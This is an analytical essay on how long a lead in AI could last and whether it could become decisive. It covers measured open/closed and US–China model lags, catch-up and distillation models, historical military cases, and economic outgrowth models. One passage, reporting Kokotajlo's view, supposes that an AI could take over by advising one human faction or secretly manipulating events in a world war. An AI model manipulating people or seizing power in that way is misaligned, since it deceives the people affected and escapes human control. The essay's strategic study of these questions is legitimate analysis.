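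In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model then available and measured the time since the leading model was last not clearly better. It treated two models as matched if their scores could plausibly have been equal, given the uncertainty in both. If it had required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

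Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best systems. If a company holds a model back for three months and its rival releases everything immediately, a measured lag of four months corresponds to a true lead of seven.

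In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at computer hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release dates of models that perform equally well. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

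AISI warns that the gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by October the best open model was six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability. Epoch's lag keeps growing until a better open model appears, whereas AISI's stops at the day of release, so the two are not directly comparable.

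In May 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. On the resulting scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

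The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI found that the same model looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek itself reported. DeepSeek's technical paper puts the lag at three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use copies of open models hosted by other companies, and these copies may perform worse than the originals.

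A single ranking can be especially misleading. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to twelve months might have disappeared. AISI and CAISI then tested the model together and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports. Both findings can be true, because a model can write answers that people like without being able to break into a browser.

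More recent estimates put China's overall lag at close to six and a half months, the figure that 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives based on dozens of tests. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap might widen to as much as nine months because of American restrictions on chips and on copying from American models.

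A lead of about six months is therefore realistic between the two countries. Among the top American companies it would be unusually long.

### How a follower catches up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is now six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without "drafting", in which Chinese companies save effort by following the leader closely, as a cyclist does. The article lists many channels for drafting, including stolen secrets, public descriptions of promising methods, smuggled chips and conversations at parties in San Francisco. A follower can also buy training material that a leader has already shown to be useful, and may pay less for it.

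Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such channels could make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' computing power. One way is to reproduce a breakthrough after seeing that it works. As with the atomic bomb, proof that something is possible encourages others to fund it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power.

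But even a company that immediately understands what the leader has done may need a new training run of about three months to copy it. If research is moving at ten times its ordinary pace, the leader would make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress in that time.

Ideas and people also move in both directions between leaders and followers. Researchers leave the leading companies for smaller ones, but the leaders can offer higher pay and hire many of the best people back. Leaders also read followers' papers and can study their open models. Epoch therefore doubts that reproducing ideas helps followers enough to offset a tenfold shortage of computing power.

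Distillation, which now loosely means training a model on a stronger model's answers, favours followers more clearly. Epoch tentatively guesses that it could let a follower reach similar abilities with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. Distilled models may do well on familiar tests but worse in general, and a leader could prevent distillation by keeping its best models to itself.

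*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have exaggerated the effect of distillation. It says that answers from a leading model are a good starting point for teaching another model to reason, but are far from the main cause of Chinese progress, which would continue without them. This is compatible with ChinaTalk's estimate, because distillation is only one part of drafting. The paper's argument suggests that a leader could block distillation completely and still have a rival close behind.

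A large shortage of computing power can produce a fairly short lag. Suppose the leader's effective computing power, counting both better chips and better software, grows tenfold each year. A follower with a tenth as much would then be 12 months behind. If distillation let it achieve the same results with a third of the computing power, its lag would fall to about six months. These growth rates are only illustrative, but faster growth by the leader would make the same shortage a shorter lag. At a hundredfold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective computing power would be six months behind even without distillation.

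ChinaTalk points out that American companies could preserve a lead by withholding models. If they held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. The gap between the best models each side has, including unreleased ones, could then grow even if the gap between their public models hardly changed.

### Why stolen software might not be enough

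Theft can close a software gap in a day, but not a hardware gap. Suppose project A's software lets each computer do three times as much research as project B's, and A also has 16 times as many computers. A can then do 48 times as much research as B. If B steals A's software, A can still do 16 times as much.

The United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours. With that advantage, A could run 16 times as many artificial researchers as B, which would make its research about eight times as fast after the discount MacAskill and Moorhouse apply for duplicated work. If B stole A's model, it would therefore draw level that day but fall behind again unless it could steal each new version too. B could also buy, rent or smuggle chips, but chips take longer to obtain than a model file and are harder to hide.

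Some technologies are hard to copy even with detailed plans. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that imitation is much harder than it was a century ago. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's new Dreadnoughts within a few years. China has struggled far more to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite extensive espionage. Much of the necessary knowledge comes from the experience of teams of engineers and suppliers, which spies can't easily steal.

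Gilli and Gilli's argument is stronger for the chips, factories and weapons that a leader would use than for the AI itself. If AI is like a stealth fighter, a project's lead could last for years after its designs leaked. But a stolen AI model, unlike a stolen blueprint, already works, so a thief with suitable computers could run it without knowing how to build it. If the model could do AI research, it might even supply the expertise that the thief lacked.

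A follower that is too far behind may be unable to use what it obtains. In her summary of Bostrom's chapter, Grace lists the ease of staying ahead, once far enough ahead, as one factor that affects the gap. The Soviet scientists who overlooked the neptunium article had the information but did not yet know why it was important. A project six months behind would probably recognise an important advance, but one behind by the equivalent of decades of progress might not have the tools to test it.

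The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), focuses more on who uses a technology than on who invents it. He argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, shift the balance of power by spreading through a whole economy. On his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without needing a monopoly on the key inventions, largely because it adopted new manufacturing machinery more widely and trained many more engineers to use it.

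By Ding's argument, a six-month lead would hardly matter if AI took decades to spread through the economy, because a follower that adopted AI widely would become more powerful than a leader that kept it in a few laboratories. Gilli and Gilli's argument suggests instead that whoever masters the hardest technologies gains a lasting advantage. The disagreement matters less if AI can be decisive without wide adoption, for example by designing a weapon that a single government can build. Ding's cases concern economic growth over several decades, so they don't rule out this possibility.

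### A model of catching up

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps modelled how quickly the technology in use catches up with the best technology known. They expected better-educated people to adopt new methods sooner. If the best technology known is taken to be the leader's, the length of a lead in their model depends on both how fast the leader advances and how fast rivals copy it.

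Let A be the leader's capability, which grows at a constant rate g, and let B be the follower's. The follower makes progress only by copying, and it copies faster when it has more to copy:

**rate of change in B = c × (A − B)**

Here c is the copying rate. At first, B may grow faster or slower than A. If B is very far behind, it has a lot to copy compared with what it already has, so it grows quickly. If B is close behind, it has little left to copy, so it grows slowly. The gap settles at the point where both grow at the same rate, g. At that point B rises by gB a year, so:

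**gB = c × (A − B)**

Dividing by cB and rearranging gives the capability gap:

**A/B = 1 + g/c**

Under exponential growth, a time lag of L years corresponds to a gap of e^(gL). Setting this equal to 1 + g/c and taking logarithms gives:

**L = ln(1 + g/c) / g**

The table starts with a copying rate of 0.1 a year. The leader grows faster in later rows, and in the last two rows copying is faster too.

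| Leader's growth rate | Copying rate per year | Capability gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 8.7 years |
| 30% | 0.1 | 4 | 4.6 years |
| 300% | 0.1 | 31 | 1.1 years |
| 30% | 1 | 1.3 | 10 months |
| 300% | 10 | 1.3 | 32 days |

These are continuous rates, so a growth rate of 300% multiplies capability by about 20 in a year. The copying rate can also be greater than 1. A follower closes 63% of a fixed gap in a year at a rate of 1, and in about five weeks at a rate of 10.

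When growth speeds up but copying doesn't, the follower's lag shrinks from 8.7 years to 1.1, while the leader goes from slightly stronger than the follower to 31 times as strong. When copying speeds up by the same factor as growth, the leader stays 1.3 times as strong however fast it grows, and the lag shrinks in proportion. Kokotajlo mistakenly overlooked a similar shrinkage in his argument about hoarded ideas.

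How long a lead lasts during a takeoff therefore depends largely on whether copying speeds up as much as research. AI could help a follower analyse the leader's products and reproduce its methods. But Kokotajlo expects spying to become only a little more successful, and obtaining chips and finishing training runs might not speed up as much as research either.

The same model applies to the six-month example. If capability doubles every year and the follower is six and a half months behind, roughly China's lag, the leader is about 1.5 times as capable. This implies a copying rate of about 1.5 a year. If growth became ten times faster and copying did not speed up, the lag would eventually fall to three months, but the leader would be 5.6 times as capable. If copying also became ten times faster, the follower would end up less than three weeks behind, and the leader would still be about 1.5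 times as capable.

In the basic model, the length of the original lead doesn't affect where the gap settles. A lead of several years will shrink if copying is fast, and a lead of only a week will grow if copying is slow. The original lead matters only until the gap settles, though that could be long enough to win a war.

Assuming that the follower does no research of its own underestimates a serious rival. If the follower's research would make its capability grow at a rate h even without copying, the gap settles at 1 + (g − h)/c. For example, if the leader grows at 30% a year, the follower's research adds 25% and the copying rate is 0.1, the gap settles at 1.5, compared with 4 without that research. If the follower's research grows as fast as the leader's, any copying will eventually bring it level. At a copying rate of 0.1, its shortfall as a share of the leader's capability halves about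 every seven years. A lasting lead therefore requires both good security and faster research, perhaps because the leader has more computers.

The equation also assumes that a follower copies more when it is further behind, which contradicts the idea that it must be close enough to copy. Economists sometimes use a version that multiplies the copying term by B/A, so that a weaker follower is less able to use what it sees. The follower's growth rate is then c × (1 − B/A), which can never exceed c. If the leader grows at 3% and c is 0.1, the gap settles at about 1.4, not much more than before. If the leader grows at 30%, the follower can't keep up, and the gap widens for as long as the leader sustains that rate.

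In this version, a modest acceleration could turn a stable lead into one that grows without limit. No one has measured which version better describes AI. The months-long lags of 2026 come from a period when followers were close behind, so they can't show what would happen to one that had fallen far behind.

### When a small lead makes a rival give up

A leader might also stay ahead because its rival stops trying. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) studied companies competing for a patent that only the first to finish would receive. They showed that under some conditions, even an arbitrarily small head start makes a rival drop out.

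The reasoning works backwards from the end of the race. Suppose both companies can work equally fast, each can see the other's progress, and luck plays no part. If the follower speeds up, the leader can speed up too and still finish first. The follower would pay for research and receive nothing, so it does better to drop out at once. With nobody chasing it, the leader can slow down and save money.

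The result depends on the follower having no chance to overtake. Suppose the patent is worth 100 and staying in the race costs 30. A follower that is certain to lose should give up, but one with a 40% chance of winning through a lucky discovery should continue, because staying is worth an average of 10 after costs. Fudenberg and colleagues call such overtaking leapfrogging. China leapfrogged France by testing a fusion bomb first. In AI, a company with little computing power might leapfrog its rivals by finding a better algorithm, which Epoch AI considers unlikely but not impossible.

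Leapfrogging can also happen when companies learn of each other's progress only after a delay. A follower might work hard in secret and be ahead by the time the leader finds out. AI companies know one another's released models but may know little about unreleased ones. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes a similar uncertainty in Washington, where people worry that tests miss something or that China has a hidden advantage, even though the tests have consistently shown Chinese models behind.

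A race for world domination also has different prizes from a race for a patent. In an ordinary market, a company can still sell an AI model that is six months behind the best, so followers have a reason to continue even when they have no hope of winning.

Fear of domination gives governments another reason to stay in the race. Suppose the follower has only a 20% chance of overtaking. In the patent race above, with a prize of 100, it would expect to win 20 at a cost of 30, so it should quit. Now suppose the winner would also rule over the loser, a harm equal to losing 100. Staying in the race then raises the follower's expected winnings by 20 and cuts its expected losses by 20, for a total benefit of 40 at a cost of 30. A government in this position should keep going at odds that would make a company quit.

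The Soviet Union's reaction to Hiroshima fits this better than it fits the patent race. The United States had demonstrated its lead very visibly, and the Soviet Union responded by spending more.

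## How wide must the gap be to be decisive?

Models of growth and copying can estimate the size of a capability gap, but not whether it is wide enough for domination. In Bostrom's growth example, a six-month lead eventually made one project 261 times as capable as its rival. Whether that would let the leader disarm the rival depends on weapons, supplies and the rival's possible responses, none of which appears in his equation. Estimating G*, the smallest gap that would suffice, requires separate evidence, most of it from past wars.

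### The Gulf War of 1991

In 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the war to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. The coalition had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. By his account, it barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, yet it destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

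Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, a little over ten times the ordinary pace. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's, but one year would not. A six-month lead would match it only if military technology advanced at 40 to 60 times the ordinary pace.

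Military histories support his picture of a one-sided war but not his comparison of troop numbers. American commanders estimated that Iraq had 545,000 troops in the region. *The Perfect Enemy* (Mueller 1995) cites a study for the US Air Force that found no more than 336,000 at the start of the war, and captured Iraqi records described in *Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991* indicate no more than 350,000. Many of these soldiers then deserted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports a congressional committee's estimate that perhaps 183,000 remained when the ground war began. The coalition had 795,000 troops at its peak, so it may have outnumbered the Iraqis by more than four to one overall, though not in every battle.

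Estimates of the coalition's losses are similar. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) puts them at 240 dead, fewer than one soldier in 3,000. Iraqi losses are much less certain. *The Wages of War* (Conetta 2003) estimates 20,000 to 26,000 Iraqi military deaths, at the low end of Aschenbrenner's range. Mueller thinks the number was probably no more than a few thousand, partly because very few Iraqi prisoners had battle wounds. Conetta attributes more than half of the deaths in his estimate to air attacks, most of them during the six weeks of bombing before the 100-hour ground war.

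### Technology, morale or mistakes?

Mueller attributes the result mainly to poor Iraqi morale and leadership. He thinks that the Iraqis had largely lost the will to fight before the bombing began, and that many soldiers had gone home on leave and never returned. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, argues that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for victory and gives more credit to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops.

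Biddle argues that neither Iraqi weakness nor coalition technology alone can explain the result. Some Iraqis surrendered at once, but the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, fired back and counterattacked. At least 600 Iraqi tanks resisted, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944. American marines fighting mainly in 1960s tanks lost fewer tanks than the US Army, which had the latest model. In training battles in the Mojave Desert, army units with the latest tanks almost always lost to well-trained opponents simulating an enemy with Soviet-designed tanks.

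Biddle argues that advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. Republican Guard troops piled sand around their vehicles instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed attackers where to aim and did almost nothing to stop a shell. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn of the American approach, so many crews were probably outside their vehicles when the shooting started.

Researchers tested this explanation with a detailed computer simulation of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American force with 68 armoured vehicles destroyed a larger Iraqi one. They changed one or two conditions at a time and reran the simulation.

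| Change from the historical battle | American vehicles lost in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis receive a warning | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning and dig in properly | Almost 50 |
| Americans lack heat-sensing sights and control of the air | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

The technology is the same in the first four rows, but American losses range from 2 vehicles to almost 50. When the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, their own losses fell from 86 vehicles to about 30. The simulation covers only one battle, and Biddle accepts that it can't be as realistic as observing a real one. Still, it suggests that no fixed number of years is enough for an easy victory. An army with a 20-year lead might overwhelm a careless opponent but take very heavy losses against a careful one.

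Superintelligent AI might give its owner better planning as well as better weapons, which would widen the gap in skill. But a rival six months behind would probably also have capable AI advisers that might at least tell its troops to dig in.

The war also shows how hard it is to predict what a technological gap is worth. According to Biddle, every published forecast overestimated the coalition's casualties, the closest by a factor of three and most by more than a factor of ten. The forecasters knew a good deal about both armies and were looking only a short way ahead, while anyone estimating the effect of weapons that a superintelligence has yet to invent knows much less.

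Finally, the coalition's goal was limited to expelling the Iraqi army from Kuwait. It left Saddam Hussein's government in power, so the war doesn't show that a 20-to-30-year lead is enough to rule a country, let alone the world.

### Beating the world of 30 years earlier

Kokotajlo's claim about a 30-year lead is bolder because he compares one state with the whole world. He expresses the advantage in Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points above another should win about 90% of the time. He thinks that at several points in history, the strongest state would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thinks the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, would have had roughly the same advantage over the whole world as it had over Poland in 1939.

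His evidence comes partly from naval history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later, and the battleship *Dreadnought* later made its own predecessors obsolete. By "obsolete" he means something like a single new ship could defeat all the old ones combined. He thinks the same is true of aircraft, and that planes 30 years ahead of their opponents could keep shooting them down for as long as their own ammunition lasted.

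These examples compare machines in battle, but conquest takes more than winning battles. A ship that can sink any fleet can still be in only one place at a time, and it needs fuel, ammunition and a port. Kokotajlo's examples from colonial history are more relevant, because in them small, technologically advanced countries conquered large empires. He thinks any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not opposed it.

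One reader of the essay objected that Germany's 1939 army would have collapsed in 1910. The reader argued that it depended on international trade, including Soviet supplies that Tsarist Russia could not have provided. It lacked the fuel and ammunition reserves to complete its conquests, and the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel or steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have taken western Europe before its economy collapsed, or spent a year or two adapting and then conquered the world. The reader thought the tanks would have run out of fuel first. Kokotajlo, who called himself "just an armchair general", conceded that this might be right.

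The objection is weaker against a project that gains its lead in the present, because the project could stockpile supplies and build factories as it went. But a very fast takeoff could leave it in much the same position as the Germans, with designs decades ahead of the mines and factories around it. The project might also depend on other countries for chips or fuel and lose those supplies as soon as a war began.

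The same reader gave Afghanistan as a counterexample. When the United States invaded, most of the serious weapons in the country dated from a war that had ended in 1989, yet the invasion ended in political defeat for the United States. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure what this implied for AI. Perhaps a lead can be large enough to defeat an army but too small to control a population. However, the United States limited the force it used, so its failure doesn't prove that a more ruthless power would have failed too.

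### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, yet it did not come to dominate the world. Readers of Grace's notes speculated about several possible reasons, without working from military records. These reasons have different implications for how wide a gap must be to be decisive.

The United States may have had too few bombs for its nuclear lead to be decisive. Unless it could quickly make more, the Soviet Union would have had time to recover between attacks. The United States also had no long-range missiles, so it would have had to rely on bombers, and a sceptical reader pointed out that the Soviet Union had good fighter planes and air defences. This reader also guessed that Stalin would have responded to an attack by overrunning the rest of Europe. If so, the Soviet Union could have deterred the United States by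 threatening America's allies, even before having nuclear weapons of its own.

The United States may also have been unwilling to try to dominate the world. Another reader argued that it would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of world domination and its own destruction. It instead proposed a negotiated solution, the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all nuclear technology under an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused, which a further reader attributed to the voting at the United Nations, where communist countries were in the minority.

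If the United States had too few bombs or no way to deliver them, its capability gap was too small to be decisive, but if it was only unwilling to attack, the gap may have been large enough. We can't tell which from history, because the United States never tried. The two explanations are also connected, since a government is less likely to start a war that it expects to be long and to bring heavy losses. A shortage of bombs explains 1945 better than 1949, because by 1949 the United States had had four years to make more. Its nuclear monopoly may therefore have been most useful just before it ended.

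The US nuclear monopoly doesn't contradict Kokotajlo's claim, because four years is far less than 30. It is closer to the running example of a six-month lead, which is worth five years of progress at ten times the human pace. A project with that lead could be in a better position than the United States was, since it might be five years ahead in every field instead of four years ahead in one weapon. But it could also be in a worse position. Grace points out that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group involved would have found it hard to do so. An AI company might have no army, just as the bomb's designers had no bombers of their own.

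### The Spanish conquests

One reader of Grace's notes gave a much older example of a decisive strategic advantage. In the sixteenth century, Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Francisco Pizarro in Peru each led a few hundred Spaniards to victory over an empire of millions. The reader argued that this wasn't a fluke, since it happened twice.

Superior weapons were only part of the reason for the Spanish victory. As other readers pointed out, the Spaniards also killed or took hostage the leaders who opposed them, and unintentionally spread diseases they were immune to. Many local rebels joined them, mistakenly expecting to keep a privileged position afterward. Most of the people fighting on the Spanish side were not Spanish, so comparing a few hundred Spaniards with millions of opponents greatly exaggerates what Spanish weapons achieved.

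Disease and local allies have different implications for a modern leader. The diseases had nothing to do with Spanish technology, and a project today couldn't count on similar luck. If the project engineered a disease, its advantage would come from a lead in biotechnology.

Local allies, however, could be available to any leader whose opponents are divided. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could also use them, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one side or secretly manipulating events. A leader that could win this way would need a smaller technological gap, because it would only have to tip the balance between existing enemies. It would also have to persuade its allies that they would fare better than Spain's allies did.

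Disease and allies helped the Spaniards in both Mexico and Peru, so neither conquest shows what their technology could have done alone. The conquests are better evidence that a small group can take over an empire than that a technological gap of a particular size is enough.

### Years, output or a single capability

A threshold in years of progress, such as Kokotajlo's 30, is easy to compare with a progress-equivalent lead. But it doesn't account for which fields have advanced, how many new weapons the leader has built, or how well its opponents would fight.

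A threshold based on world output accounts better for quantity. Christiano uses one in his guest section of Grace's notes, where he asks how productive a small team would have to become to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader objected that this threshold is too high, since a project could gain a decisive advantage by controlling a small but important part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

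Given that objection, the threshold can be defined as a single capability that defeats a particular defence. Aschenbrenner uses this kind of threshold when he suggests that a lead of "mere months" could be enough, because the first superintelligences might be able to shut down an opponent's military by hacking, or threaten its leaders with swarms of drones. He doesn't claim that those months would bring 20 or 30 years of progress in every kind of weapon.

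Nuclear weapons are the main reason a lead in years or output may not be enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if its military capability leapt ahead too quickly for other states to keep up or intervene. It would also have to undermine its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The paper sets out these conditions to test the case for an AI race and doesn't argue that superintelligence would meet them.

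The threat of retaliation can deter even a state that would win the war. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the United States might ultimately defeat China in an all-out war but would not be willing to lose a major city to do so. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to prioritize "highly survivable" nuclear systems, which an enemy could not reliably destroy in a first strike. A state with such weapons can be far behind in technology and wealth and still be too dangerous to attack.

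A capability ratio can't show whether a lead is decisive against a nuclear-armed rival, because that depends on how many of the rival's weapons would survive and reach their targets. Aschenbrenner's own example of missile defence is an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 missiles. That is a great success in a conventional war, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the three that got through could have destroyed three cities. Another ten years of general progress, or twice the output, would help the leader only if it stopped those last three missiles or prevented their launch.

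Aschenbrenner recognises that nuclear weapons are an obstacle, but he thinks superintelligence could overcome it by locating submarines, sabotaging nuclear forces, or building thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. His argument therefore depends on which capabilities the leader gains as well as on how long the lead is.

The reader who criticised Kokotajlo's German example suggested that two states could have a decisive strategic advantage at once, as the United States and the Soviet Union both had enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Neither country had such an advantage by Bostrom's definition, because neither could dominate the other.

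Until a leader found a way to stop nuclear retaliation, it might be strong enough to conquer most of the world but unable to give orders to the few states with nuclear weapons. Even after disarming those states, it would still need enough people or machines to control them.

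## Can the leader outgrow all its rivals together?

A leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. If its economy became many times larger than all the others combined, it could outbuild and outspend every possible opponent. It would have to outgrow all its rivals together because they could trade with one another, share what they know and pool their resources.

### A small group against the whole world

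Paul Christiano made the main objection in his 2014 guest section of Grace's notes. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with better technology will do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's small size. The group will also usually want to sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. In a war, the group might refuse to supply an enemy, but Christiano expects allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions remain.

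He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its budget would then buy what normally costs $10 trillion. In a later comment, he noted that $10 trillion is still a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. World output is roughly $100 trillion, so the team would need a 100,000-fold rise to match it. The team would have to double its productivity about every two weeks to gain even a 10,000-fold advantage from a six-month lead.

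Christiano considers such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He also mentions that a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% if its kind of research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the economy. However, this would have to surprise investors, who would otherwise have already put their money into such research. He thinks a company that did become dominant would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize everyone else's.

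He was much less doubtful about major powers and accepted that they could pull ahead and win a war. A project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large part of the world's spending, so he would call it a coalition of states.

### How a small lead in size could grow

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output, setting aside military intervention. He assumes that AI and robots will eventually do mental and physical work, so a country can turn its output into more workers. Those workers produce more output, which pays for still more workers, and growth keeps accelerating. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

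Davidson's simplest model has no trade and no copying between countries. Each country's output, Y, grows in proportion to its own square:

**rate of change in Y = k × Y²**

Here k is the same constant for every country. An economy twice as large adds four times as much output each year, so its percentage growth rate is twice as high. An economy that starts with output Y₀ has output Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) after time t.

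Suppose the leader starts with an output of 1.1 and the follower with 1.0.

| Leader's growth | Follower's growth over the same time | Leader's share of total output |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 52% |
| 10-fold | 5.5-fold | 67% |
| 100-fold | 10-fold | 92% |
| 1,000-fold | 10.9-fold | 99% |

If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at 52%.

The follower is on the same growth curve as the leader, a fixed time behind. Davidson gives the example of a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's. At today's growth rate of 3%, that puts it 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

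A leader six months ahead would need its economy to double about every 26 days to become 128 times as large as the follower's. If both economies doubled every two years, the leader's would be only 19% larger. These figures are for the whole economy, including mines, factories and robots, not only software. Davidson thinks doubling times of a few weeks may be possible at the limits of technology.

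### Trading blocs

Countries that trade extensively grow together, so Davidson compares trading blocs instead of separate countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other but not with the United States, and everyone had the same technology, their bloc would outgrow the United States.

With two more followers added to the example above, the leader starts with 27% of total output. If the three followers grow separately, the leader's share reaches 79% by the time its output has grown a hundredfold. If they grow as one economy, their combined output starts at 3.0 against the leader's 1.1, and the leader's share falls below 1% by the time theirs has grown a hundredfold.

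The leader therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter could reach that share through clever bargaining. Its share would shrink towards zero if it stopped trading, so it would have little leverage, and a deal that kept everyone's share constant would seem natural and fair.

A lead in AI might raise a country's share of world output above one half. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would have about 73% of world output. If China's did so instead, China would have two thirds. But Britain started with a very small share and took generations to increase it, so the comparison is no reason to expect the same effect from a lead of months.

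Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for essential goods, such as advanced computer chips, which no country can make alone without a huge loss of productivity. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. He thinks a leader could accept such a loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, or could avoid most of it by withdrawing from trade gradually.

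The result depends on the leader and the rest of the world losing the same fraction of their production. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two thirds of its production while the rest of the world lost one third, its share would fall to 43%, and its rivals could then outgrow it.

### Would rivals stick together?

Kokotajlo counts a successful coalition as a project in its own right, but he doubts that the leader's rivals would unite. A coalition could keep its discoveries from the leader only if it stopped all its members from leaking or selling them, which probably means putting a few people in control. He expects two or three coalitions of almost equal strength, as often happens among states, in which case nobody would have a decisive strategic advantage.

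Christiano sees less need for secrecy or central control. He expects a coalition to look much like the existing world economy, in which companies pay to use one another's private technology. A project that refused to trade would lose access to that technology and the income it needed for computers and other equipment. Kokotajlo answered that a government could tax the whole economy to fund a project that kept its discoveries secret, so the project's budget would grow with the economy.

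A coalition that outgrew its rivals might then split. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. If 51 of them formed a bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. He thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc of countries together, and that a single country's government could stop half its economy from breaking away.

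### When knowledge spreads

Hanson argues that growth is usually spread across an economy instead of confined to one part of it. He objects that in Bostrom's picture of a takeoff, one project advances quickly while the tools on sale to everyone else barely improve, as if the project shared nothing with the rest of the world. Yudkowsky agrees that sharing explains why the leading country has not kept pulling further ahead of the next. Knowledge helps produce more knowledge, which would widen the leader's advantage if that knowledge did not also spread to other countries. He and Hanson disagree about whether an AI project's improvements would stay inside the project.

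The two-economy example can include this kind of sharing if each economy's growth rate depends on its own output plus some fraction of the other's. When nothing is shared, the leader has 92% of total output after growing a hundredfold. If the fraction is one half, the leader has 60%, and if it is nine tenths, 53%. If everything is shared, the leader never has more than its original 52%. A leader therefore loses most of its advantage in growth even if it keeps half its advantage in knowledge.

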